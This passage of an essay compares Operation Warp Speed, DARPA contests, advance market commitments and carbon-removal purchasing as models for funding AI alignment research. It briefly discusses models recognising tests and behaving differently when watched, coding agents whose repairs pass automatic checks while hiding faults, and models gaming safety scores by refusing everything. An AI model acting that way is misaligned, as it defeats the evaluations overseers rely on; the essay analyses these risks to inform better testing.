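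Regulatory Focus notes that the FDA did its own analysis of Moderna's data instead of relying on the company's. Speed weakened this check somewhat. According to Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Logistics*, the agency had not verified all the extra data Moderna sent in early December, when the advisory meeting was less than two weeks away. But it had reviewed the planned early analysis, which already supported the application.

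### What went wrong

The program missed its production target. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original goal of 300 million. The total reached 226 million by 29 March.

Several candidates also fell behind. Sanofi's first version produced a weak immune response in older adults, so the company changed it and began another phase 2 trial. AstraZeneca had contracts for 300 million doses of a vaccine that the FDA never authorised. Officials had planned for such failures, and Pfizer and Moderna made up for most of them.

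Manufacturing caused a more alarming failure. Emergent BioSolutions made the bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca at a plant in Baltimore. In early 2021, Emergent contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality checks found the problem before anyone received doses from the batch, unlike at Cutter in 1955. Janssen's trial had shown that its vaccine worked, but officials needed separate tests to show that a particular factory was making it properly.

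The trials were also too small to detect rare side effects. Early monitoring found about 11 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Volunteers in Pfizer's trial had received about 43,000 doses, too few to expect even one such reaction. On 13 April 2021, health officials recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. Officials could find and respond to these problems because doctors reported them and each one harmed only the person vaccinated.

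When the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine, nobody had data beyond two months after vaccination, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). The trials had shown that the vaccines prevented illness over that period, but not how long protection would last or how well the vaccines would work against new variants.

### What Warp Speed did not have to build

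The program's timeline of less than a year excludes the earlier work it relied on. Research on earlier coronaviruses had made the spike protein an obvious target. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA technology. Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine used the same altered virus as its earlier Ebola vaccine. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its technology and saw no need to repeat them for COVID-19.

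The means of testing existed too. Pfizer recruited volunteers at 152 sites, and Moderna used 99 centres across the United States. NIAID combined several existing trial networks, some of which had spent years testing HIV vaccines and treatments. The FDA had decades of experience in judging vaccines and the legal power to reject them. Warp Speed's money could speed up this work because the people and institutions were already in place. It could not have produced an experienced regulator or a settled definition of a successful vaccine trial in a few months.

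### The equivalents in alignment

Alignment funders could copy several parts of the program now. They could back methods that rest on different assumptions, although the methods might still share a weakness, such as relying on people's ability to judge a model's answers, just as the vaccines shared a target. Funders could also pay for testing environments before anyone knows which methods will need them, and let outside experts see raw results while an experiment is still running, as a trial's monitoring board does.

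Early manufacturing is harder to copy safely. Unauthorised vaccine can be stored without harming anyone, but a developer that trains a powerful model before it has a sound alignment method may create a danger even before release, because the model might act against the developer's wishes during testing or somebody might steal it. Early production would be a mainly financial risk only if the developer had strong containment.

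Mass production is also a much smaller problem for alignment. A company can copy software almost for free, whereas Warp Speed had to pay for factories, glass vials and trained staff. Its first dose contracts made up $8.75 billion of the $12.8 billion awarded by November 2020. An alignment program of the same size would have to spend most of its money on something else, most obviously better testing.

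AI developers have no equivalent of a phase 3 trial. Vaccine researchers got an answer in about four months because COVID-19 was common, with about 56 cases per 1,000 people per year in Moderna's placebo group. AI developers could study much rarer faults, since they can run a model millions of times. But more runs would not necessarily reveal faults that only a more capable model could cause, and a model that detects the test is no longer blinded, so it may behave differently than it would in use.

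AI also lacks a regulator that licenses models on evidence that they are aligned. UK AISI can investigate a model and publish unwelcome findings, which makes it more like a monitoring board than the FDA. A government could give some agency the power to refuse a licence, but the agency would still need to know what evidence to demand. In June 2020, the FDA could tell companies exactly what result would satisfy it. An AI regulator would have to rely much more on judgement, and companies could dispute its decisions more easily.

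### A Warp Speed for AI

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, July 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed using the model to build an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. He thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic because the leading researchers work for private companies and the government had little wish to run their work. Instead, the government would define the goal, set the benchmarks and tests, and fund ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. It would also coordinate computing power and protect the work from foreign spies. He was certain that, with the right coordination, reaching the goal would take one year.

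Laye complained that companies used vague terms such as "powerful AI", so he was right to include definitions and tests among the government's tasks. But Warp Speed is weak evidence that a government can produce them quickly. The FDA only had to choose a threshold for a disease that doctors could already diagnose. Officials in Laye's program would first have to decide what counts as a year of AI progress, and then stop companies from finding easy ways to raise the score, as the models in Epoch AI's experiment did.

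His plan is also for a capability program, and he set no test of whether the automated researcher would be aligned. If the program succeeded, developers would soon have far more capable systems and much more research to check. The public work on tests is the most useful part for alignment, and a government could fund it without trying to speed up AI.

Warp Speed's leaders published three conditions for choosing a vaccine, though not for deciding which other problems suit their approach. A candidate needed good animal or early human data, a realistic chance of starting phase 3 between July and November 2020 and getting a result by mid-2021, and a process that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by then. Some alignment methods have promising early results, and software is easy to copy, but none could meet the phase 3 condition because researchers have not agreed on what a phase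 3 trial of an alignment method would be. A funder applying these conditions to alignment would conclude that developing such a trial comes first.

### How the vaccines score on the four properties

The FDA stated its criterion before the decisive trials began, and a vaccine that did not work was very unlikely to meet it. Regulators, companies and most scientists accepted the results, although many people still refused the vaccines.

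Testing a vaccine was harder than testing the atomic bomb. Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its vaccine within days in January 2020, but it needed 30,000 volunteers and most of the year to find out whether the vaccine worked. Trials were still cheap compared with making and buying hundreds of millions of doses. This is mildly encouraging for alignment, because it shows that a crash program can succeed even when checking a solution takes much longer than inventing it. But the funder must be willing to pay for a slow test and wait for the result, and the test must be good enough to justify the wait.

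## DARPA challenges: public contests with a measured finish

The leaders of the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed chose their contractors and paid for most of the work. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, instead announces a task, a date and a prize for each challenge, and lets almost anyone enter. It narrows the field through qualifying rounds and ranks the finalists by measuring what their machines do. These contests cost far less than a crash program, but they depend even more on the test, because the organisers must design it before they know who will enter or how entrants will attempt the task.

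### Driverless vehicles in the desert

By 2002, more than ten years of military funding for driverless ground vehicles had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA's *Rules* promised no contract or other reward beyond the prize, but committed the agency to repeating the race about once a year until somebody won or its authority to award the prize expired in 2007.

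On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted the course and none covered eight miles. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) describes what stopped them. Carnegie Mellon University's Hummer, which had cost about $3 million in parts and labour, went furthest. It broke off its front fender and lost its sensors, so it could steer only by satellite positions. It left the road, wedged itself on a rock and caught fire. One truck got stuck on a rock the size of a football, and another stalled on a hill because it could not open its throttle.

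DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. 195 teams applied, and DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) describes how the agency reduced them to 23. Staff watched five-minute videos from 136 teams and visited 118, whose vehicles each made three runs over a 200-metre course. They invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event at a California speedway, with obstacles and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. Teams that did well at each stage, including the video, tended to do well in the 132-mile race. A funder of alignment research can't validate early tests this way, because nobody has a trusted final result to compare them with.

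DARPA closed the area around the route more than two months ahead and revealed the exact course two hours before the start. On 8 October 2005, Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, won by about 11 minutes at an average of 19.1 miles per hour. Three other vehicles finished within ten hours. A fifth, the truck TerraMax, finished the next morning, after DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it.

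| Contest | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 53 minutes | $2 million |
| 2007 | Staged city streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | Most points for speed and obeying traffic rules | $2 million |

### Why the first failure was useful

After the 2004 race, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, said, "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course." He wanted more people to work on navigation software, and his staff asked the teams what they had learned. The race had cost about $13 million, not counting the unclaimed prize, and Tether estimated that the teams had done at least four or five times that much research for free. He had an obvious interest in calling the race a success, but the 2005 results support his view. Twenty-one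 of the 23 vehicles travelled at least eight miles that year, further than any had in 2004.

The failure was informative partly because DARPA could still rank the vehicles by the distance they had covered. Engineers could also see what had stopped each one, such as a rock or a broken fender. The result was unambiguous, so military leaders knew by the evening of 13 March that they could not yet have driverless supply convoys.

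The teams could also measure their own progress without DARPA. Stanford's team first ran a complete prototype of its vehicle, Stanley, in December 2004, then had it drive itself for hundreds of miles, with a separate group in charge of testing.

The prize's contribution is harder to measure. The 2005 course was shorter and ran through a different part of the desert, and sensors and computers would have improved anyway. Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) conceded that the race's effects on driverless vehicles were not easy to quantify.

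Reaching the finish line also demonstrated only one kind of driving. Stanley faced no city traffic, and DARPA told Congress that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments remained a challenge. The agency therefore held the 2007 contest in a staged city, where vehicles had to drive in traffic and obey California's driving rules.

### Planting flaws in real software

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that used language models to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA awarded each of them $2 million (DARPA, 2024). *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper about its system, explains that the finalists had three unscored practice rounds before the scored one.

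Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the competition's own records. Several of them were on the winning team, though the organisers supplied the data and also took part in the study. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, including the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not recall a published repair. In some tasks the flaw could be anywhere in the program, and in others it was in a recent change. Because the organisers knew where they had put the flaws, they could check answers easily.

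A team earned 1 or 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and 3 to 6 for a repair that removed it without breaking the program. It earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. It could also link its findings about the same flaw, gaining up to 7 points if the links were right and losing up to 7 if they were wrong. All submissions except these links lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. The organisers reduced a team's points on any task where many of its submissions were wrong.

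The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Those rates, 86 and 68 percent, were up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier, though the tasks were different. A repair took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 for each successful submission, not counting two years of engineers' time.

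The table shows the five highest-scoring teams. The other two scored 105.0 and 9.6.

| Team | Points | Submitted patches that were correct | Final prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | None |

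Theori won $1.5 million although more than two-thirds of its patches were wrong, while Shellphish came fifth without submitting a wrong one. Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few tasks, and without them it would have finished second. Still, a team that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6 percent of its points for that task. Such a small penalty makes sense if a bad patch mainly wastes a programmer's time. An alignment contest, where a false success could be dangerous, would need a far harsher penalty.

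### What the ranking measured

Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking mostly reflected which systems kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because the Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which came last, lost its central computer when it ran out of memory. An ordinary technique that feeds a program vast numbers of altered inputs could find around half the planted flaws. A system that reliably applied well-known methods would have finished in the top three.

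The ranking was meaningful because anyone who wants to use such a system should care about reliability. But a funder would have learned much less from it about which research ideas were best, because Zhang and colleagues could not tell from a low score whether a team's methods were weak or its computers had crashed.

They also checked how often a repair passed the tests but was still wrong. They gave the planted flaws to two general coding agents and kept the repairs that passed every automatic check: the program still built, the attack no longer worked, and the functional tests succeeded. Security experts then reviewed these repairs and rejected 20 of 53 by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent. Some repairs hid a crash without removing its cause. One stopped an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on the number of steps, and another left an image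 library producing the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two top-scoring finalists did better, but Team Atlanta still got about 16 percent of its patches wrong and Trail of Bits about 21 percent.

These are measured rates of false success in a field where checking is comparatively easy. Programmers can read a patch and mostly agree about what the software should do, but the review still took one person about a week for each agent. Zhang and colleagues note that general-purpose models improved markedly at this work in early 2026, so the rates may be lower now. Nobody has comparable rates for alignment methods, because alignment researchers have no equivalent of the expert who can read a patch and decide whether it is correct.

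A scoring rule can fail more crudely, by rewarding entries that do nothing. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked and defended programs on a network. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports one competitor's calculation that an entry that did nothing would have come third. The equivalent in alignment is a model that gets a perfect safety score by refusing every request.

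DARPA had two partial checks on whether the AI Cyber Challenge teams' systems were useful beyond the contest. First, the systems found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had repaired 12. Second, the agencies set aside another $1.4 million for teams that put their systems to use in critical infrastructure (The Record, *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, 2025). Deployment is closer to the contest's purpose than a score on planted flaws, though it doesn't prove benefit.

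### Program managers and their exams

DARPA runs most of its research without a contest. A program manager, usually a specialist who serves for a few years, defines a problem, picks teams to work on it, sets milestones, moves money between projects and ends those that fall behind. CLARA, a program on AI whose behaviour people can verify, is typical. It offers up to $2 million a project, for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. The break between the phases is a stage gate, a point at which a team must show agreed evidence to receive more funding.

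DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that a manager has to answer before a program starts. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, drew them up. For the first seven, the manager explains without jargon what the researchers are trying to do, then covers how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, what the risks are, how much it will cost and how long it will take. The eighth is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

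The last question largely serves as a success criterion. The final exam gives the teams a target, and the midterm gives the manager grounds for stopping a project before it has used up its budget. An alignment researcher could answer the first seven questions reasonably well, and might propose removing one known fault from one model as the midterm. The final exam is much harder to write, because it should show that the method would still work on a more capable system that might recognise the exam.

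*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and colleagues, argues that this way of funding suits research with a definite mission, on an early-stage technology with much room to improve, in a field that existing firms and funders serve badly. Alignment fits this description fairly well, although AI companies now pay for much of the work.

Goldstein and Kearney studied project selection at ARPA-E, the American energy agency built on DARPA's model. Its program directors tended to choose proposals that expert reviewers disagreed about, and traditional peer review would have selected a different mix. Choosing disputed proposals did not noticeably worsen projects' short-term performance. This is encouraging for alignment research, where experts disagree a lot and a committee might reject every proposal that one faction disliked. But an energy director can find out within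 a year or two whether a battery stores more electricity, while an alignment director with the same freedom to fund unpopular ideas would be much less likely to discover which ones were bad.

### AICRAFT

In 2026 DARPA tried a small version of its approach on alignment. It funded AICRAFT, a program in which the technology company AE Studio lends engineers to alignment researchers. AE Studio believes that most of these researchers have more ideas than time to test them. It planned to choose six researchers, give each a team for two weeks, and possibly extend promising projects by three months. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the pilot and receive $1,000. The engineers would do more than 60 hours of work, and the program would pay for computing and access to advanced models.

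AICRAFT is therefore push funding, without a race or a prize. Applicants had to submit a 500-word summary by 27 March 2026. AE Studio asked for a hypothesis engineers could test about alignment, interpretability or AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned). It also asked what signal applicants would look for after two weeks, so they set the interim test for their own projects. AE Studio judged the proposals, interviewed the promising applicants, and would recommend the best pilots to DARPA.

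When AE Studio advertised the program, one reader asked who would judge the proposals, what the judges thought alignment was, and what published work would have been competitive. A judge who wants today's models to be more reliable would choose different projects from one who worries about AI that designs its own successors, or one who thinks researchers need an entirely different kind of AI. AE Studio replied that its own staff would judge, but it hesitated to be more specific because it wanted many kinds of ideas. It preferred ideas with high potential that would otherwise go untested.

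That is a defensible way to spend a little money on exploration. A narrow published standard would have excluded some of the neglected ideas AE Studio was looking for. But the open criteria leave DARPA without a clear way to decide whether the pilots succeeded. AE Studio also chooses the ideas, runs the experiments, and hopes the pilots will lead to much larger government spending, so it has an interest in reporting promising results. DARPA would need people outside the company to check those results before paying for a bigger program.

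Another reader objected to the military's involvement, arguing that armed forces want AI that is dangerous by design, so research that makes AI obey them would not make AI safe. A defender replied that the military will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that AICRAFT pays for basic research, not weapons. Others had asked who would own the results and what researchers would have to do before publishing them. The moral dispute also affects the success criterion, because the objector would count a system that reliably follows a commander's orders as a failure, even though it would be aligned on one common definition.

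DARPA has since announced a broader program with the National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes it as a way to study AI problems that matter for national security but companies neglect. University researchers will get access to advanced models and large-scale computing, according to DARPA (2026). This access is also push funding, provided in kind rather than in cash.

### What a contest could measure in alignment

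An alignment contest is most plausible where people can already check the answer. Organisers could plant faults in a model and score teams much as DARPA scored the software teams, for finding a fault, showing an input that triggers it, and removing it. They could also test each team's repairs against the attacks that all the teams had found, as DARPA did, so that a team could not win by fixing only the cases it knew about. They should also require the repaired model to remain useful, because a model that refuses everything might otherwise win.

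Such a contest could fail informatively, as the 2004 race did. If fifty well-prepared teams tried to remove a known tendency to deceive and none succeeded, the result would be public and hard to explain away. Grant programs seldom produce such clear failures, because each grantee writes its own account of what it achieved.

Success would be harder to interpret. A capable model may behave well because it recognises the contest, whereas Stanley could not drive differently because DARPA was watching. DARPA hid the route until the last moment so that teams could not rehearse, but hiding the test from a model is much harder. The organisers would also plant only the kinds of fault they could imagine. They could give extra points for reproducible faults that nobody had planted, but they could not count those that every team missed.

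A winner might therefore have solved little beyond the contest itself. This did little harm in 2005, because nobody treated Stanley's win in the desert as grounds for sending it into a city, and DARPA set a harder test two years later. An AI developer that won an alignment prize would be tempted to cite it as evidence that its next system was safe. The organisers could reduce this risk by stating beforehand which models and faults the result covered, and by repeating the contest for each new generation of models, though they could not make developers wait for the next contest before releasing a system.

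### How the contests score on the four properties

DARPA had to state its criteria in advance because teams would not enter without knowing what counted as winning. Checking the results was fairly cheap. The 2005 event cost about $7.8 million, almost four times the prize, but Tether's estimate for 2004 implies that the teams' own work was worth several times what the agency spent.

The contests differ most in how hard it was to pass without solving the problem. A vehicle had to be able to drive in the desert to finish the 132-mile course, but a software repair could pass every automatic test and still be wrong. A bad alignment method would probably be even easier to mistake for a good one.

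Competitors accepted DARPA's tasks by choosing to enter, and anyone watching could see which vehicle finished first. In an alignment contest, the ranking would mean little to researchers unless they agreed that the task was worthwhile. AE Studio could postpone that question by leaving its criteria open, but a contest organiser would have to settle it before publishing the rules.

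## Advance market commitments: paying for a product that meets a specification

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a set specification. The sponsor pays for units that customers receive, whereas DARPA paid its winners for a demonstration and did not promise to buy their machines. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to encourage the development of vaccines for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people in poor countries.

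### Why a firm needs the promise

Drug companies neglect these diseases partly because the patients have little money. But a firm may also refuse to develop a vaccine that buyers could afford. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm must spend $300 million on research and a factory, and can then make 100 million doses for $2 each. It needs $5 a dose to break even. But once it has spent the $300 million, it gains by selling at any price above $2, and a large buyer can use this to push the price down to $2.50. The firm then loses $250 million. If it expects this, it won't develop the vaccine, even though the buyer would rather pay $5 a dose than have no vaccine.

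Researchers face the same hold-up problem when a funder can declare afterwards that their work fell short. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the AMC as a solution. The sponsor fixes its subsidy before the firm invests and gives up the chance to bargain later. The promise must be binding, because a sponsor who could withdraw it would have the same power over the firm as the buyer who offers $2.50.

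### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the first AMC, for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. The scheme's goal was to prevent an estimated 7 million childhood deaths by 2030 (MSF Access Campaign, 2020).

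The specification was a target product profile, a list of the minimum requirements that a product must meet. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* required, among other things, that the vaccine should:

- cover the strains responsible for at least 60 percent of invasive disease samples in the target region, including three strains common in Gavi's countries
- produce an immune response no worse than that of an already licensed pneumococcal vaccine
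- be about as safe as the licensed vaccine, or safer
- need no more than three doses in a child's first year, with the first at six weeks or earlier
- keep for at least 24 months at 2 to 8 °C

The second requirement let companies use immune response as a surrogate measure of protection, which the FDA refused to allow for the first COVID-19 vaccines. This was safer here because trials had already shown that the licensed vaccine prevented disease, so a similar immune response was good evidence of protection. An alignment funder has no accepted method for making such a comparison.

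An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile. Gavi's *How it works* explains that UNICEF, which bought the vaccines, could sign full supply agreements only for those the committee had approved. The committee's independence helped because the companies, the buyer and the donors all had a financial interest in the decision.

### How the money followed supply

A supplier had to promise to provide doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, a cost Gavi and the recipient countries would share. The $1.5 billion fund was in addition to those payments. The plan assumed a need for 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised to supply a given share of those doses earned the same share of the fund.

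GSK, for example, committed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the total, which entitled it to $225 million. The donors paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose, so GSK would receive $7 for roughly its first 64 million doses and at most $3.50 for the rest. If the price before the donors' supplement had stayed at $3.50, this first contract would have brought GSK about $1.3 billion over ten years. Pfizer made the same commitment, and both firms later agreed to supply more.

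Tying the money to promised supply gave firms a reason to build enough capacity. If the fund had simply paid the extra $3.50 on every dose until it ran out, a single supplier could have collected all of it with a small factory, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) point out in *Advance Market Commitments*. That would have taken about 14 years at 30 million doses a year, and just over two at 200 million. A bigger factory would have earned the supplier the same total, only sooner.

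Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that a sponsor should care about the lowest price a firm will accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the firms would refuse the lower price, although the exact figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. They concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90. In June 2020, the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply 10 million doses a year for ten years at $2, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

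### What the promise changed

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and firms were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in those countries were getting the full course. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

That estimate is of lives saved by the vaccine, not by the AMC, though the two are easily confused. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the AMC with saving those lives and speeding up the vaccine's development and distribution by about five years. But suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid comparison group, because nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the AMC.

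The best comparison Kremer, Levin and Snyder found is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had caught up only at the rotavirus rate. This is some evidence that the AMC sped up supply, but the two vaccines' results could differ for many other reasons. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, which introduces outside evaluations of the paper, calls its methods "spreadsheet empirics". Kremer, Levin and Snyder also helped design the AMC.

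They argue that the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up the use of the vaccine, because each $83 spent on the vaccine saved a year of healthy life. That is a good argument for a vaccine already known to work, but it would not justify an AMC for an alignment method that might only appear to work, because adopting it sooner could do harm.

### Close and distant products

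Kremer and colleagues distinguish products that are technologically close from those that are distant. The pneumococcal vaccine was close, so its sponsors mainly had to persuade firms to build factories. For a distant product, sponsors must persuade firms to do the research, and they know much less than the firms do about whether it will succeed.

Sponsors find it harder to write the specification for a product that is decades away, because they can't foresee what form it will take. The profile for the pneumococcal vaccine required a liquid injected into muscle or under the skin. This was reasonable when the leading candidates were injections, but a similar rule for a distant vaccine might rule out a better nasal spray. If the sponsors left out such details, a firm could earn the subsidy with a vaccine that clinics couldn't use. The sponsors of a distant vaccine would also have no licensed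 product to use as a standard.

One safeguard is to make the customer pay part of the price. A health ministry is unlikely to pay toward a vaccine that meets the specification but doesn't suit its clinics. Kremer and colleagues consider this requirement important for products far from completion and perhaps unnecessary for those close to it. It works because the ministry wants the vaccine to protect children. It may not work for AI alignment, because a developer might be willing to pay for an unsound method that satisfied regulators.

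The pilot held back some of its money for later suppliers, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter. For a product that is still far from ready, holding money back would reduce the reward for being first, and the first success is what the sponsor most needs. Politics also favours products that are nearly finished. Their makers have more reason to lobby, and may press for specifications that fit their own product and exclude their rivals'. Politicians prefer results that arrive while they are in office. The pneumococcal AMC therefore shows that the mechanism can work for a product that is almost ready, but it is weak evidence about research as uncertain as alignment.

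### Buying carbon removal

Carbon removal is a harder test. In 2022 a group of companies launched Frontier, an AMC to buy about $1 billion of permanent carbon removal by 2030. In June 2026 buyers including Google, Stripe and Anthropic added $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier can easily specify the product, a ton of carbon dioxide taken out of the air or ocean and kept out, but it cannot always tell whether a supplier has delivered it.

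Direct air capture is the easiest method to check. A machine uses chemicals to extract carbon dioxide from the air, and the operator can meter the gas that goes into storage, then subtract the emissions from running the plant. Enhanced weathering is harder to check. A company spreads crushed rock on farmland, where it reacts with water and carbon dioxide to form dissolved compounds that hold the carbon. Soil samples can show how much rock has dissolved, but some of the carbon may escape later.

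Ocean alkalinity enhancement is harder still. A company adds alkaline material to seawater so that the surface can absorb more carbon dioxide. Currents carry the treated water away, and some may sink before it has absorbed much, so researchers have to estimate the result with ocean models. For methods that use plant waste, researchers must also estimate what would have happened to the waste otherwise, which nobody can observe.

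*Verification Confidence Levels for carbon dioxide removal* (Chay, Klitzke and colleagues, 2022) rated six methods from 1 to 5. At level 1, existing measurements and models are unlikely to establish that any permanent removal took place. At level 3, they can establish that it did, but with significant uncertainty about the amount. At level 5, only small uncertainties remain. The ratings depend on how many steps in the calculation are uncertain and how much each could change the total. CarbonPlan's *CDR verification* puts direct air capture at 4 to 5. In 2022, adding dissolved alkaline material to the ocean rated 3, and adding minerals that still had to dissolve rated 1 to 2.

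### Paying less for uncertain tons

Frontier pays differently depending on how well it can check the result. It offers research grants, part of which it pays when a team reaches a milestone, and small "prepurchases," which it pays for before delivery. Under its larger contracts, called offtakes, it pays an agreed price per ton only when the company delivers. Only the offtakes are pull funding in the full sense. *Quantifying delivered carbon removal as a buyer of early technologies* (Klitzke, Hausfather and Ransohoff, 2022) recommends grants for methods at level 1 and considers larger purchases reasonable from level 3.

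They also propose counting fewer tons when the measurement is less certain:

*delivered tons = net tons × (1 − uncertainty discount)*

The table gives their hypothetical example of two suppliers that each offer 100 tons.

| | Direct air capture | Enhanced weathering |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 5 | 2 |
| Offered price per ton | $800 | $250 |
| Part of that price spent on measurement | $20 | $40 |
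| Uncertainty discount | 5% | 34% |
| Tons counted as delivered | 95 | 66 |
| Cost per delivered ton | $842 | $379 |

Enhanced weathering remains cheaper despite its large discount. Klitzke and colleagues argue that removing 10,000 tons with 60 percent confidence is better for the climate than removing 1,000 tons with 90 percent confidence. The discount also rewards companies for improving their measurements, because they can sell more tons when uncertainty is lower. In May 2026, experts quoted in Carbon Pulse's *Open system CDR scale hinges on cutting 'uncertainty discounts', panellists say* said that uncertainty was raising costs and limiting the growth of methods used in open environments.

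The discount is reliable only if the estimate of uncertainty is. Chay and colleagues warn that when scientists understand a process poorly, they may also misjudge how uncertain they are, and a buyer could then credit many tons that never existed. They therefore distinguish "ton mode", in which a buyer relies on the tons in its carbon accounts, from "exploration mode", in which it pays to learn whether a method works and should not claim the tons.

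Frontier started buying carbon removal before the rules for verifying it were complete. In 2022 no outside body had a protocol for permanent removal. For ocean methods, Frontier worked with scientists at the non-profit [C]Worthy on interim requirements. Frontier's *Marine CDR measurement rubric* describes these as a tool for buyers while formal protocols developed. For offtakes, Frontier now requires an approved organisation to issue the credits under an approved protocol. By March 2026 it had reviewed seven issuers and approved four, according to its *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes*. Its criteria tell issuers to avoid selling credits themselves or charging fees that depend on how many they issue. Issuers must also control conflicts of interest between suppliers and verifiers, for example by choosing the verifier themselves and rotating it regularly.

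This approach has helped at least one difficult method, ocean alkalinity enhancement. In 2025 Planetary delivered the first verified credits for it, and Frontier (2025) then arranged for its buyers to pay Planetary $31.3 million for 115,211 tons of carbon removal. Frontier (2026) says buyers can now measure this removal confidently at well-studied sites, using protocols that allow for uncertainty. But Frontier is a buyer judging a method it has paid for. Large-scale use would also still depend on ocean models that people trust.

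### Purchases and deliveries

Frontier's *Progress*, updated in October 2026, lists contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons, an average of about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent.

Many deliveries are not due for years, so the low figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of the contracts have failed. Deliveries are growing quickly, and about 63,800 of those tons arrived after November 2025. But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports that many companies missed delivery dates or supplied less than they had promised, because of failing equipment, long waits for storage and delays in verification. Frontier expects that some tons will never arrive.

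Under an offtake agreement, buyers lose little if a delivery is late or fails, because they haven't paid for it. They have much less protection against a delivery that passes verification without having removed the carbon. Nobody can tell from Frontier's totals how many verified tons are like that. An alignment funder would face a more serious version of this problem, because paying only on delivery protects the funder's money but doesn't protect anyone from an unsound method.

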